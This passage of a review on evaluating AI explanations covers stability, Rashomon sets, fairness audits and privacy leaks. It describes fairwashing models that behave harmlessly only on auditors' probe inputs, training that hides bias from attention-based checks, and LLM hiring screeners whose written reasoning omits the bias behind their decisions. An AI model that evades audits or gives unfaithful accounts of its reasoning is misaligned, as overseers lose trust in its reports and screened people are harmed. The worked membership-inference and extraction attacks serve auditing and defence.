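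The null results are also limited in scope, because they measure how well features classify unfamiliar text, not whether the features describe the model correctly. Smith and colleagues point out that a model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder may be working as intended. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the results matter little to someone who uses autoencoders only to discover unknown features. They matter more to an auditor who wants to use a feature labelled "harmful request" to monitor a model in new conditions.

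### Why a stable explanation may still be false

*Local stability* describes how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If $e(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, the evaluator looks for the largest change within a small distance $\epsilon$:

$$S(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\|e(x')-e(x)\|.$$

A low value means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. An applicant who corrects a typing error, for example, should get much the same reason as before, but that reason may still be false.

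Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by their weaker qualification:

$$\text{score}=\min\left(\frac{\text{income}}{50{,}000},\ \frac{\text{savings}}{10{,}000}\right).$$

Two applicants each have savings of £5,000, which is worth 0.5. One earns £24,900, worth 0.498, so income limits the score and slightly more savings would not raise it. The other earns £25,100, worth 0.502, so savings limit the score and slightly more income would not raise it. A correct explanation of how to raise the score therefore switches from income to savings over a £200 difference in income. An explanation that always gives income and savings equal credit would be perfectly stable ($S=0$) but would mislead both applicants.

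Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that evaluators should not always reward explanations for staying the same across inputs. A changing explanation is evidence of a fault only where the model's behaviour is steady, so evaluators should compare changes in the explanation with changes in how the model responds.

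Choosing a more accurate model does not reliably make explanations more stable. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) compared explanations of whole models across many datasets and generally found no significant relationship between accuracy and stability.

### Different reasons from equally good models

Retraining can change an explanation even if accuracy stays the same. For most problems, many different models perform about equally well, and researchers call this collection the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model available, the set contains every model with

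$$L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Rawal and colleagues define the set by similar predictions instead, which is a stricter condition, since two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

They compare a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose these are the weights on income and repayment record in two lending models, with each feature measured in standard deviations from the average, and a lender approves anyone who scores above zero. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the models make the same decision for about 96% of applicants, so their accuracies can differ by at most about four percentage points. Both models reject an applicant whose income is one standard deviation below average and whose repayment record is two below, but income lowers the score most in the first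 model and repayment record lowers it most in the second.

| | Contribution of income | Contribution of repayment record | Score | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0.7, 0.3) | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.3 | Income |
| Model B (0.5, 0.3) | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | Repayment record |

Both models refuse the applicant, and both explanations are correct. Suppose the applicant acts on model A's explanation and raises their income to one unit above average. Model A would now approve them with a score of 0.1. But if the lender has since switched to model B, the applicant scores −0.1 and is still refused.

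Some evaluation methods do not detect this difference. Rawal and colleagues describe measures that treat a linear model's weights as the ideal explanation and check whether an explanation ranks the features in the same order. Income has the larger weight in both models, so an explanation that ranks income first scores well for either one. The correct explanation of model B's refusal would get a lower score because it ranks the repayment record first.

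An explanation applies to a particular version of a model. To judge whether it is likely to hold after retraining, one can check how many other models with about the same performance it also holds for. If it holds for many of them, that suggests it reflects the data, but it still doesn't explain the models that rely on something else.

### Do findings about explanation methods carry over?

The choice of method can change an explanation even when the model and input stay the same. Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to one patient whom a neural network had classified as diabetic. Plain gradients gave the most importance to a measure of family history, while SHAP gave it to glucose. Body mass index counted towards diabetes according to LIME and integrated gradients, but against it according to SHAP. Users have to choose between such methods, usually by relying on studies of other models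 and data.

Those studies often disagree, as the CEBaB and LIBERTy studies did about generated and matched texts. Even a modest change within one task can affect the results. In Huang and colleagues' instruction-following task, the model's confidence in its answer predicted errors very well when prompts were longer (0.93) but no better than guessing when the researchers reworded them (0.49).

Kantamneni and colleagues show that a favourable result can depend on the dataset and on the methods used for comparison. Earlier research on a single dataset had found that classifiers built from autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary ones. In their tests across many datasets, the autoencoder classifiers won only 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder classifiers could use features from the whole text instead of only its last token, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary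 classifiers could also use the whole text.

The type of model may matter too. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), autoencoder features classified shifted images better than the original activations did, the reverse of the usual result for language models. The vision and language studies used different tasks and comparisons, so the type of model may not be the only cause of the difference.

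Results from models with planted behaviours also transfer poorly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applied four techniques for examining a model's internals to 61 such models, trained with seven methods, and compared how interpretable each method made them. The ranking of the training methods rarely stayed the same when the family of behaviours or the base model changed, even when the behaviours were equally strong. The paper ranked training methods, not explanation techniques, but its results mean that a technique's success on one planted behaviour may depend heavily on how researchers planted it. The paper recommends testing techniques on models that differ in training objective, training data and base model.

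The measures used to compare explanation methods can fail on new data as well. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites research by Chrysostomou and Aletras, who found that common faithfulness measures can be misleading on text from an unfamiliar domain. One precaution is to score random explanations on the new data. If a method scores no better than the random explanations, its high score on the original data is no reason to use it on the new data.

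## Fairness

Whether an explanation can reveal unfairness depends on what fairness means. Researchers have proposed many definitions, most of which compare either groups or individuals. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out the main ones. Let $A$ be a protected attribute such as race or sex, $Y$ the real outcome and $\hat Y$ the model's decision, with 1 as the favourable value. Write $P_a$ for a probability among people with $A=a$. Three common definitions of group fairness require the following to be equal for groups $a$ and $b$:

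- *Statistical parity* compares the rates of favourable decisions: $P_a(\hat Y=1)=P_b(\hat Y=1)$.
- *Equalised odds* compares those rates among people with the same real outcome $y$, whichever it is: $P_a(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y)=P_b(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y)$.
- *Predictive parity* compares how often favourable decisions turn out to be right: $P_a(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1)=P_b(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1)$.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, and a lender approves exactly those people. The lender makes no mistakes and satisfies the second and third definitions, but the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. To make them equal, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would not.

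*Individual fairness* requires similar people to receive similar outputs:

$$d_Y\bigl(f(x),f(x')\bigr)\le L\,d_X(x,x').$$

$d_X$ measures how much two people differ in relevant respects, $d_Y$ measures how much their outputs differ, and $L$ limits how large $d_Y$ can be relative to $d_X$. Someone has to decide which differences are relevant, as they do with which features are spurious. *Counterfactual fairness*, a special case, requires that the decision stay the same if the person's protected attribute were different, along with everything it causally affects. A simpler test changes only the attribute in the input.

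### Why a zero attribution proves little

Suppose a lender's model approves everyone in one postcode and refuses everyone else. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in that postcode, the approval rates are 80% and 20%. The model does not use the applicant's group as an input, so the marginal SHAP value for group is zero. That explanation is faithful to the model, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence of equal treatment.

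Now suppose half of each group would repay, wherever they live. Among people who would repay, the model approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails equalised odds as well as statistical parity. It passes predictive parity, because half of the approved applicants in each group repay. It also passes the simple swap test, because changing an applicant's recorded group doesn't change the decision. A test of counterfactual fairness could detect the problem if group membership affects where people live, but it requires a causal model.

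Conditional Shapley values do attribute part of the decision to group membership. If the groups are the same size, the average approval rate is 50%. Knowing that someone belongs to group A raises the expected rate to 80%, so an approved member of group A gets an attribution of 15 percentage points for group and 35 for postcode. These attributions show only that group and decision are associated. They would be the same if the model used repayment records instead of postcode and those records differed between the groups in the same way.

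A non-zero attribution does not prove unequal outcomes either. The lender could add points for members of group B to offset the effect of the postcode, which would give group membership a non-zero attribution while bringing the approval rates closer together. Comparing the rates directly is the simplest way to find a gap. The explanation then identifies the postcode as the source of the gap, so people can judge whether the lender has a good reason to use it.

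Proxies like this also occur in practice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research in which Raghavan and colleagues found that a commercial hiring tool can disadvantage a group even when its inputs exclude protected attributes.

### Using attributions to find and reduce bias

When the protected attribute appears in the input, attributions may be more informative. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate-speech detection, where a classifier may label a comment toxic partly because it mentions a particular group. They used five models and comments that mentioned race, gender or religion, leaving out those with slurs because slurs are reasonable evidence of toxicity.

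For each comment $x$ about group $g$, they replaced the identity words with words for every other group $g'$ in the set $G$ and computed the comment's *individual unfairness*:

$$\mathrm{IU}(x)=\Bigl|f(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\ne g}f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr)\Bigr|,$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic, and gives the same comment 40% when it is about Christians and 50% when it is about Jews. The average of the last two is 45%, so the individual unfairness is 25 points. Because the formula averages before it compares, opposite differences can cancel. Probabilities of 90% and 50% for the other two groups would give a score of zero.

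Wang and colleagues then applied 16 variants of common attribution methods. For each comment, they measured the model's reliance on identity by the largest attribution, positive or negative, given to any identity word. They checked how strongly this reliance correlated with individual unfairness. The table shows some of the results for BERT on comments about race, along with two measures of faithfulness.

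| Method | Correlation with individual unfairness | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | −0.90 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 3.20 |
| Integrated gradients, overall size | 0.57 | 4.81 | 3.02 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.45 | 10.68 | −0.36 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | −2.77 |
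| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 2.30 |
| Plain gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.77 | 6.16 |

Occlusion removes a word and records how the output changes. Gradient methods produce a list of numbers for each word, because the model represents each word as a list of numbers. Averaging the list lets positive and negative values cancel. Measuring its overall size avoids this, which may be why it detected bias better.

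Wang and colleagues conclude that attributions are useful for flagging biased predictions. Attributions correlated less strongly with bias in Qwen3-4B, a larger language model, where the best correlation was 0.32. But when the researchers split its predictions in half by the size of the gradient on identity words, individual unfairness averaged 5.02 points in the half with larger gradients and 0.09 in the other. Asking Qwen3-4B whether its own predictions were biased worked much worse. The 86 it flagged, out of 4,000, were less biased on average than the rest.

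Occlusion succeeds partly because of the test's design, since occlusion deletes the same words that the unfairness measure replaces. Both methods also need a list of identity words, and anyone with such a list can measure the unfairness directly by swapping the words. But the list can be incomplete. For gender, attributions to a handful of pronouns detected bias almost as well as attributions to the full list of 222 words per gender.

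More faithful methods were not better at detecting bias. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network, had the best scores on both faithfulness measures but a lower correlation than attention. Wang and colleagues point out that the faithfulness measures cover every word in the comment, whereas detecting bias depends only on the identity words. The faithfulness measures also involve hiding words, while individual unfairness is measured by replacing one group with another. A developer who chose an explanation method by its faithfulness score could therefore pick one that detects bias poorly.

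Attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked differently trained or prompted versions of each model by their average reliance on identity words, then compared this with a ranking by individual unfairness on new comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as simply measuring individual unfairness on a validation sample. They suggest that efforts to reduce bias also change the attributions, so a model with smaller attributions is not necessarily less biased. For group fairness, neither approach predicted the ranking better than chance.

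Finally, attributions were useful in training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for reliance on identity words, much as Ross and colleagues penalised models for using marked features. With integrated gradients, the racial gap in BERT's false negative rate, the share of toxic comments it missed, fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the penalty did not reliably reduce both kinds of unfairness. The version selected for the smallest gap in false positive rates had a gap of 3.3 points, compared with 1.0 for the original model.

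Such a penalty could also teach a model to hide its reliance on identity words. When Wang and colleagues checked the retrained models, occlusion still detected the remaining bias, but attention had become much less useful for this, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. Auditors should therefore not rely on the explanation method the developer used in training.

### Fairwashing and its detection

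Developers can also conceal bias deliberately. According to Popoola and Sheppard, Aïvodji and colleagues formalised *fairwashing* in 2019 as building a substitute model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations. The developer presents the substitute as an explanation of the real model, which still makes the decisions.

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how a discriminatory model can fool LIME and SHAP. Their models discriminated on realistic inputs but followed a harmless rule on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations attributed the predictions to a harmless feature.

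In January 2026, Rawal and colleagues tested whether measures of explanation quality would expose this deception. They recreated the attack in ten settings, using data on credit and criminal justice. Each model based its real decisions on sex or race alone. For each model, they wrote a correct explanation with the protected feature as the most important, and false ones with a harmless feature in its place. A measure passed if it scored the correct explanation above the false ones.

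The prediction gap on unimportant features failed in seven of the ten settings, and the gap on important features failed in three. Both measures alter inputs, so they can trigger the same harmless rule that produced misleading LIME and SHAP explanations.

Rawal and colleagues' own measure, AXE, passed all ten tests. It uses only real records. To score an explanation that names race, AXE finds the people most similar to the applicant in race alone and uses the model's decisions about those people to predict its decision about the applicant. The score is the share of correct predictions. In one setting with the COMPAS data, AXE scored the correct explanation 0.99 and the false one 0.74.

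The test suited AXE because a single feature determined every decision. When a model combines many features, no single one will predict its decisions almost perfectly, so a low score is less suspicious. An auditor who receives only the false explanation also has no correct one to compare it with. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the decisions, not whether the model uses it. In the postcode example, an explanation that named the applicant's group would score about 0.8, even though the model never receives the group as an input.

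### Two experiments on people's decisions

An explanation can mislead people about fairness even if everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Its accuracy is 93.7%, which sounds impressive but is below the 94.8% it would get by predicting success for everyone.

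The 83 participants each saw eight candidates and the model's predictions, and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about the model's developers. Another also saw accuracy statistics. The last group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and the real exam results of three similar candidates. These details were accurate but did not show how the model worked. The real results even made the bias harder to notice, because most Black men in the data had passed.

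Participants who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with an average of 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed 89.3% of its mistakes, compared with 75.3%. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people who saw the least information raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

The effect on ratings of fairness was less clear. Participants rated the model as fairer with respect to race when they saw more information (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.9), but differences in their ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics were not statistically significant. The study shows that irrelevant detail can increase support for a discriminatory model. This finding can't be extended to explanations in general, because no group saw a relevant explanation, such as one showing that the model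 used only race and sex.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested explanations of bias. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole under each of three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's likely ethnic bias. The chart showed which group the bias harmed, how large it was, and how much each feature contributed. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to Black and white candidates and to men and women, so that these histories could not account for differences in the decisions between groups.

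Daish and colleagues measured bias as the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates. This gap was smallest with the chart, and they conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer. However, participants made different numbers of decisions in the three conditions, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. The last row of the table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce if participants were right 60% of the time for both groups, which is close to their actual overall accuracy.

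| | Alone | AI recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average racial gap in accuracy (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance alone (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions in an earlier simulation. But chance could account for the whole reduction in the table. The gap between men and women also fell, from 24.5 to 11.0 points, although the charts concerned only ethnic bias. Comparing the same number of decisions in each condition would be a better test.

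The two experiments' results are compatible because they tested different things. Correll and colleagues added irrelevant detail to a model that actually discriminated, and measured how often people agreed with it. Daish and colleagues added charts about bias and measured bias in participants' own decisions, but they generated the bias figures at random and balanced the AI's recommendations across groups. The charts did not significantly change how often participants followed the AI (56.6% with charts, 58.9% without), so the study does not show that people learned to reject biased advice. Participants also found the system harder to use with the charts.

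### Bias that written reasoning does not mention

Language models that screen job applicants can explain each decision in words. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether these explanations reveal bias. They gave several models the same CVs with different names to signal race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

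The models' written reasoning gave neutral grounds for these decisions. *Race and gender bias as an example*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, reports "zero evidence" of the bias in the reasoning. This is a serious form of the omission that hint tests detect. Someone reading a single explanation sees plausible reasons for accepting or rejecting the candidate, and can detect the bias only by comparing decisions on many matched CVs.

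The models still showed bias when Karvonen and Marks gave them anonymous CVs that listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Colleges may differ in prestige as well as race, so to test whether race explained the bias, they also intervened on the models' activations. Using separate, artificial data, they found directions that distinguished race and gender, and moved each activation along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups. This greatly reduced the bias from college names, which suggests that the models had inferred race. Across all the tests, the intervention kept bias below 2.5 percentage points.

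A reader on LessWrong objected that the prompts said very little about the job. One of the researchers accepted this, explaining that the CVs were too varied to suit one detailed job description. The size of the bias in real hiring is therefore uncertain, but the comparison of matched CVs still shows that the reasoning left out something that affected the decisions.

Other evidence suggests that written reasoning reveals some bias but not all of it. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models and found a correlation below 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) train a separate model to score reasoning for fairness, so that a system can give less weight to biased reasoning. This can help only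 if the written reasoning shows some sign of the bias in the decision.

An audit can also miss bias by checking the wrong groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found that they favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled candidates. Employers cannot count on human reviewers to correct the bias either. *Linguistic Triggers* describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI advice that favoured some races. The participants followed the advice up to 90% of the time.

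### Are explanations equally accurate for everyone?

An explanation method can be less faithful to a model for some groups than for others, even if the model itself treats the groups equally. Suppose a simple explanation agrees with a lender's model for 95% of applicants in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for 65% of the rest. Its overall agreement is 92%, but more than a third of the smaller group would get a wrong explanation of the lender's decision. Evaluators can find this gap only by measuring faithfulness separately for each group.

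Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, give an example of the harm that could result when explanations are better for one gender than another. A diagnostic system makes the same mistake for a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The explanation of the woman's diagnosis reveals the error and her doctor corrects it, while the explanation of the man's highlights plausible symptoms and his doctor accepts the wrong diagnosis.

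Dhaini and colleagues tested for such differences by applying six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to five language models. One dataset contained 1,610 sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". They compared the explanations on seven measures covering faithfulness, stability under small changes to the input, and complexity. Every method showed statistically significant gender differences in some settings, including when the researchers trained the models only on balanced data. They conclude that the explanation methods are the main source of the differences.

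With so many sentence pairs, however, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so its size matters too. The task was to identify gender, so the model had to process the male and female versions differently. The results therefore do not show how large the differences would be in a medical or lending system.

Earlier research on tabular data suggests other causes. Mhasawade and colleagues, as cited by Dhaini and colleagues, found that small samples, differences between training and test data, and model complexity can affect how much LIME's faithfulness differs between groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the quality of language models' written justifications differed between demographic groups, but its measure of faithfulness uses only the models' outputs and does not test their internal reasoning.

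Popoola and Sheppard propose a stricter standard. They require explanations to have the same distribution for people with the same relevant features, whatever their group:

$$P\bigl(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,A=a\bigr)=P\bigl(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,A=b\bigr).$$

Here $E(X)$ is the explanation and $X_{\text{rel}}$ contains the relevant features. This standard can reveal a model that approves two similar applicants from different groups but penalises one group more heavily for debt. But when the standard is used to test explanation methods, an unfaithful method can do better than a faithful one. The bar exam model fails Black men because of their race and sex, so a faithful explanation must differ between a Black man and a white man with the same grades. Explaining both results by grades would satisfy the standard but hide the discrimination.

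## Privacy

An explanation could help an auditor check whether a model protects the sensitive information in its data, but it could also reveal that information to whoever reads it. Researchers have studied the risk of leaks much more than the use of explanations in privacy audits.

### Explanation as a privacy check

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) lists helping compliance officers as one benefit of explanations. An officer might want to know whether a model has memorised individual records, or whether it infers attributes, such as race, that people did not disclose. There is little evidence that explanations can reveal either, and most of it comes from studies of attacks.

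For memorisation, the most relevant explanations are those that list influential training records. The influence of a training record $z$ on the output for a record $y$ is

$$I_y(z)=L(y,\theta_{-z})-L(y,\theta),$$

where $L$ is the model's error on $y$, $\theta$ its parameters, and $\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after training without $z$. If a model has memorised a patient's record, removing that record should greatly increase the error on that patient. The record should therefore rank high in the explanation of its own output.

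Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured how often an explanation reveals that the record being explained was in the training data. They used simple models trained on about 2,000 records. Explanations that listed the five most influential training records included the record being explained for 63% of hospital patients, 24% of photographs of dogs and fish, and 21% of people in a US census dataset. These figures do not measure memorisation, because a record can rank first even if its influence is small.

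They also argue that feature attributions should reflect memorisation. One of their networks classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones, so it had in effect memorised many labels. Attributions from LIME and SmoothGrad did not distinguish the training records from the new ones, which they suggest may be a flaw in those methods. But an auditor who has the training data can detect the memorisation from the gap in accuracy, without explaining the model's predictions.

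Duddu and Boutet predicted people's race or sex more accurately from a model's explanations than from its outputs, even when the model did not receive the sensitive attribute. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) describes the experiment in a review of 25 studies of attacks. The result does not show that the model infers race. The lender's model, for example, used only postcode and never computed an applicant's group, but a reader could guess the group from an explanation that named the postcode. Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence that a model has inferred race, because they reduced the bias from college names by intervening on the model's activations.

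### Three kinds of leak

Attackers can use explanations for three purposes:

- *Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, give the example of a model that recommends treatments for one disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record helped to train it also learns that the patient has the disease.
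- *Model inversion* means reconstructing private information about a person, from one hidden attribute to a whole record. The person may be in the training data or may be a customer whose case the explanation describes.
- *Model extraction* means building a copy of the model. This mainly harms the model's owner, but an attacker can use the copy to prepare attacks on people's data.

Extraction is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose a lender computes

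$$\text{score}=10+2x_1+5x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is income in tens of thousands of pounds and $x_2$ is years in the current job. The gradient is $(2,5)$ for every applicant, so one gradient explanation reveals both weights. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and four years in the job scores 36. Subtracting 6 for income and 20 for the job leaves the constant, 10, and the applicant has the whole model. With 1,000 features, one gradient and one score would still be enough, whereas scores alone would take 1,001 well-chosen applications.

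The gradient of a neural network varies from input to input, so copying the network takes more than one, but each gradient contains a number for every feature. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Milli and others copied a classifier of handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Counterfactual explanations also help with copying a model because they lie close to the boundary between two decisions. In another study, a copy made from 1,000 queries that returned counterfactuals agreed with the original on about 93% of census records.

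If the same lender's average applicant earns £40,000 and has three years in the job, the SHAP values for the applicant above are $2(3-4)=-2$ for income and $5(4-3)=5$ for the job. Someone who obtains these values and knows the weights and averages can recover the applicant's £30,000 income and four years in the job by reversing the calculation, which is called inversion. Toma and Kikuchi showed that a linear model's inputs can be recovered exactly from exact SHAP values. Luo and colleagues recovered approximate inputs from more complex models in tests on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The features that mattered most to the model were generally the easiest to recover.

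### Why a gradient can reveal membership

Training reduces a model's error on its training records, which pushes the decision boundary away from them. Far from the boundary, small changes to the input barely affect the output, so the gradient is small. New records lie near the boundary more often, where the gradient is larger. Shokri and colleagues summarise this difference with the variance of the explanation,

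$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi)=\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$ and $\bar\phi$ is the average attribution. A low variance suggests that the record was in the training data.

For example, a logistic regression with weights 3 and 1 has gradient $p(1-p)\,(3,1)$ when it predicts a probability $p$. If it gives a training record a probability of 0.99, the gradient is about $(0.03,\,0.01)$ and the variance is 0.0002. If it gives a new record 0.70, the gradient is $(0.63,\,0.21)$ and the variance is 0.088, about 450 times as large.

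Shokri and colleagues tested this signal on neural networks trained on six datasets:

| Data | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack using gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 600 | 100% | 75% | Succeeded |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Succeeded |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
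| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
| US census | 104 | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

The attack failed where the model was about equally accurate on training records and new ones. But a gap in accuracy was not enough for the attack to succeed. The CIFAR-100 network had the largest gap, yet gradient variance differed so much between photographs that it hid the signal.

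The correlation between the size of the gradient and membership in the training set also depends on the number of features. In artificial data with up to about 100 features, there was almost no correlation. The records fill such a space densely, so the decision boundary has little room to vary, and training records are as likely as others to lie near it. A correlation appeared between about 1,000 and 10,000 features, then weakened as the number rose further because the network could no longer fit its training data. The exact range depended on the size of the network.

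### Explanations that show training records

An explanation that lists influential training records can directly reveal that a person's record was in the training data, since every listed record comes from that data. Shokri and colleagues found that this risk is often higher for small groups. The table shows how often a record was among the five listed to explain the model's output for that record.

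| Group | Share of the data | Records disclosed | Average for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients aged 10 or under | 0.2% | 100% | 63% |
| African American patients | 19% | 66% | 63% |
| Hispanic patients | 2% | 61% | 63% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people in the census | 3% | 40% | 21% |
| Black people in the census | 10% | 16% | 21% |
| People under 20 in the census | 5% | 1% | 21% |
| Photographs of birds, labelled as fish | 0.6% | 84% | 24% |

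Unusual records tend to have more influence because the model has few similar ones to learn from. The exceptions fit this explanation. The census model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and only three of the 2,510 people under 20 did, so the model can learn one rule for nearly all of them without relying on any individual. Some groups are very small, however, and the youngest patients made up only about four of the 2,000 records in each run.

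Shokri and colleagues queried the explanations repeatedly and recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training records for the photographs, which had 2,048 features each. The same method recovered only 4% to 5% of the patient and census records, which had just over 100 features.

### How much does the explanation add?

A successful attack that uses an explanation does not prove that the explanation caused the leak. In the logistic regression above, anyone who sees the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70 can already guess which record was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend measuring *marginal leakage*, the attack's success with the explanation minus its success without it:

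$$\Delta=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q).$$

Here $M$ measures the success of attacker $A$, $o$ is the model's output, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the attacker's background knowledge, and $Q$ the number of queries allowed. If an attack is right 60% of the time with the output alone and 63% with the output and explanation together, the marginal leakage is three percentage points.

Some leaks look smaller when measured by marginal leakage, which is what an explanation reveals beyond what the service already releases. Shokri and colleagues found that an attack combining the explanation with the model's prediction and its error on the record did no better than one using only the strongest of the three. Liu and colleagues reported an explanation-guided attack with an AUC above 0.91 on CIFAR-100, but a version without explanations also improved considerably on earlier attacks. An explanation may add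 much more when the service otherwise returns only a decision.

In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) found that counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of membership inference on recordings of brain activity from 58% to 77%. The size of this increase is hard to interpret, because some attacks in the same study were only 26% accurate, far below the 50% that guessing would achieve on a balanced test.

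Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no kind of explanation is uniformly unsafe. The risk depends on whether an explanation preserves the particular information that an attack needs. In one study of counterfactuals, an attack reached an AUC of 0.68 on home-loan data but stayed close to 0.5 in several tests on census and diabetes data.

Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, found similar variation across datasets when the attacker had a collection of counterfactuals and some comparable data but no access to the model. The attack's AUC was 0.60 to 0.69 on COMPAS, the smallest dataset, and 0.49 to 0.53 on the other three.

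### Average accuracy or confident identification?

An attack's average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, identifies ten training records with certainty, and guesses at random on the rest. The attack is right only 50.25% of the time, even though it has exposed ten people's presence in the training data. Many researchers therefore report the *true-positive rate*, the share of training records identified, at a low *false-positive rate*, the share of other records wrongly identified as training records.

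The choice of metric can change how large a privacy risk an explanation appears to pose. Huang and colleagues compared two attacks that use explanations of image classifiers to identify training records. The first applied the same variance threshold to every record's explanation. The second compared each explanation's variance with the values from models trained with and without that record. On CIFAR-100, their AUCs were similar, at 0.65 and 0.67. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first identified 0.2% of training records and the second identified 2%.

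One method in Babaei and colleagues' study returns a real training record as the counterfactual for each query. On the home-loan data, an attack on these counterfactuals had an AUC of only 0.53, but it identified 4.7% of training records at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Even with a low false-positive rate, the reliability of an identification depends on what share of the candidates were in the training data. If half of them were, a true-positive rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% mean that about 95% of identifications are correct. If only one candidate in 1,000 was, about 2% are correct. Measuring very low false-positive rates also requires a large test set, since 0.1% of 500 records is less than one record.

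Attack success at a low false-positive rate is a better main measure of harm to individuals than average attack success, but researchers should report both, along with separate results for vulnerable groups. Oksuz and colleagues add that researchers who attack only the most vulnerable records should report how many records they left out.

### How explanations reach an attacker

Oksuz and colleagues identify five routes, each of which calls for different protection:

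| Route | How the attacker gets the explanation | What can limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The service returns it in reply to the attacker's query | Less revealing explanations and limits on queries |
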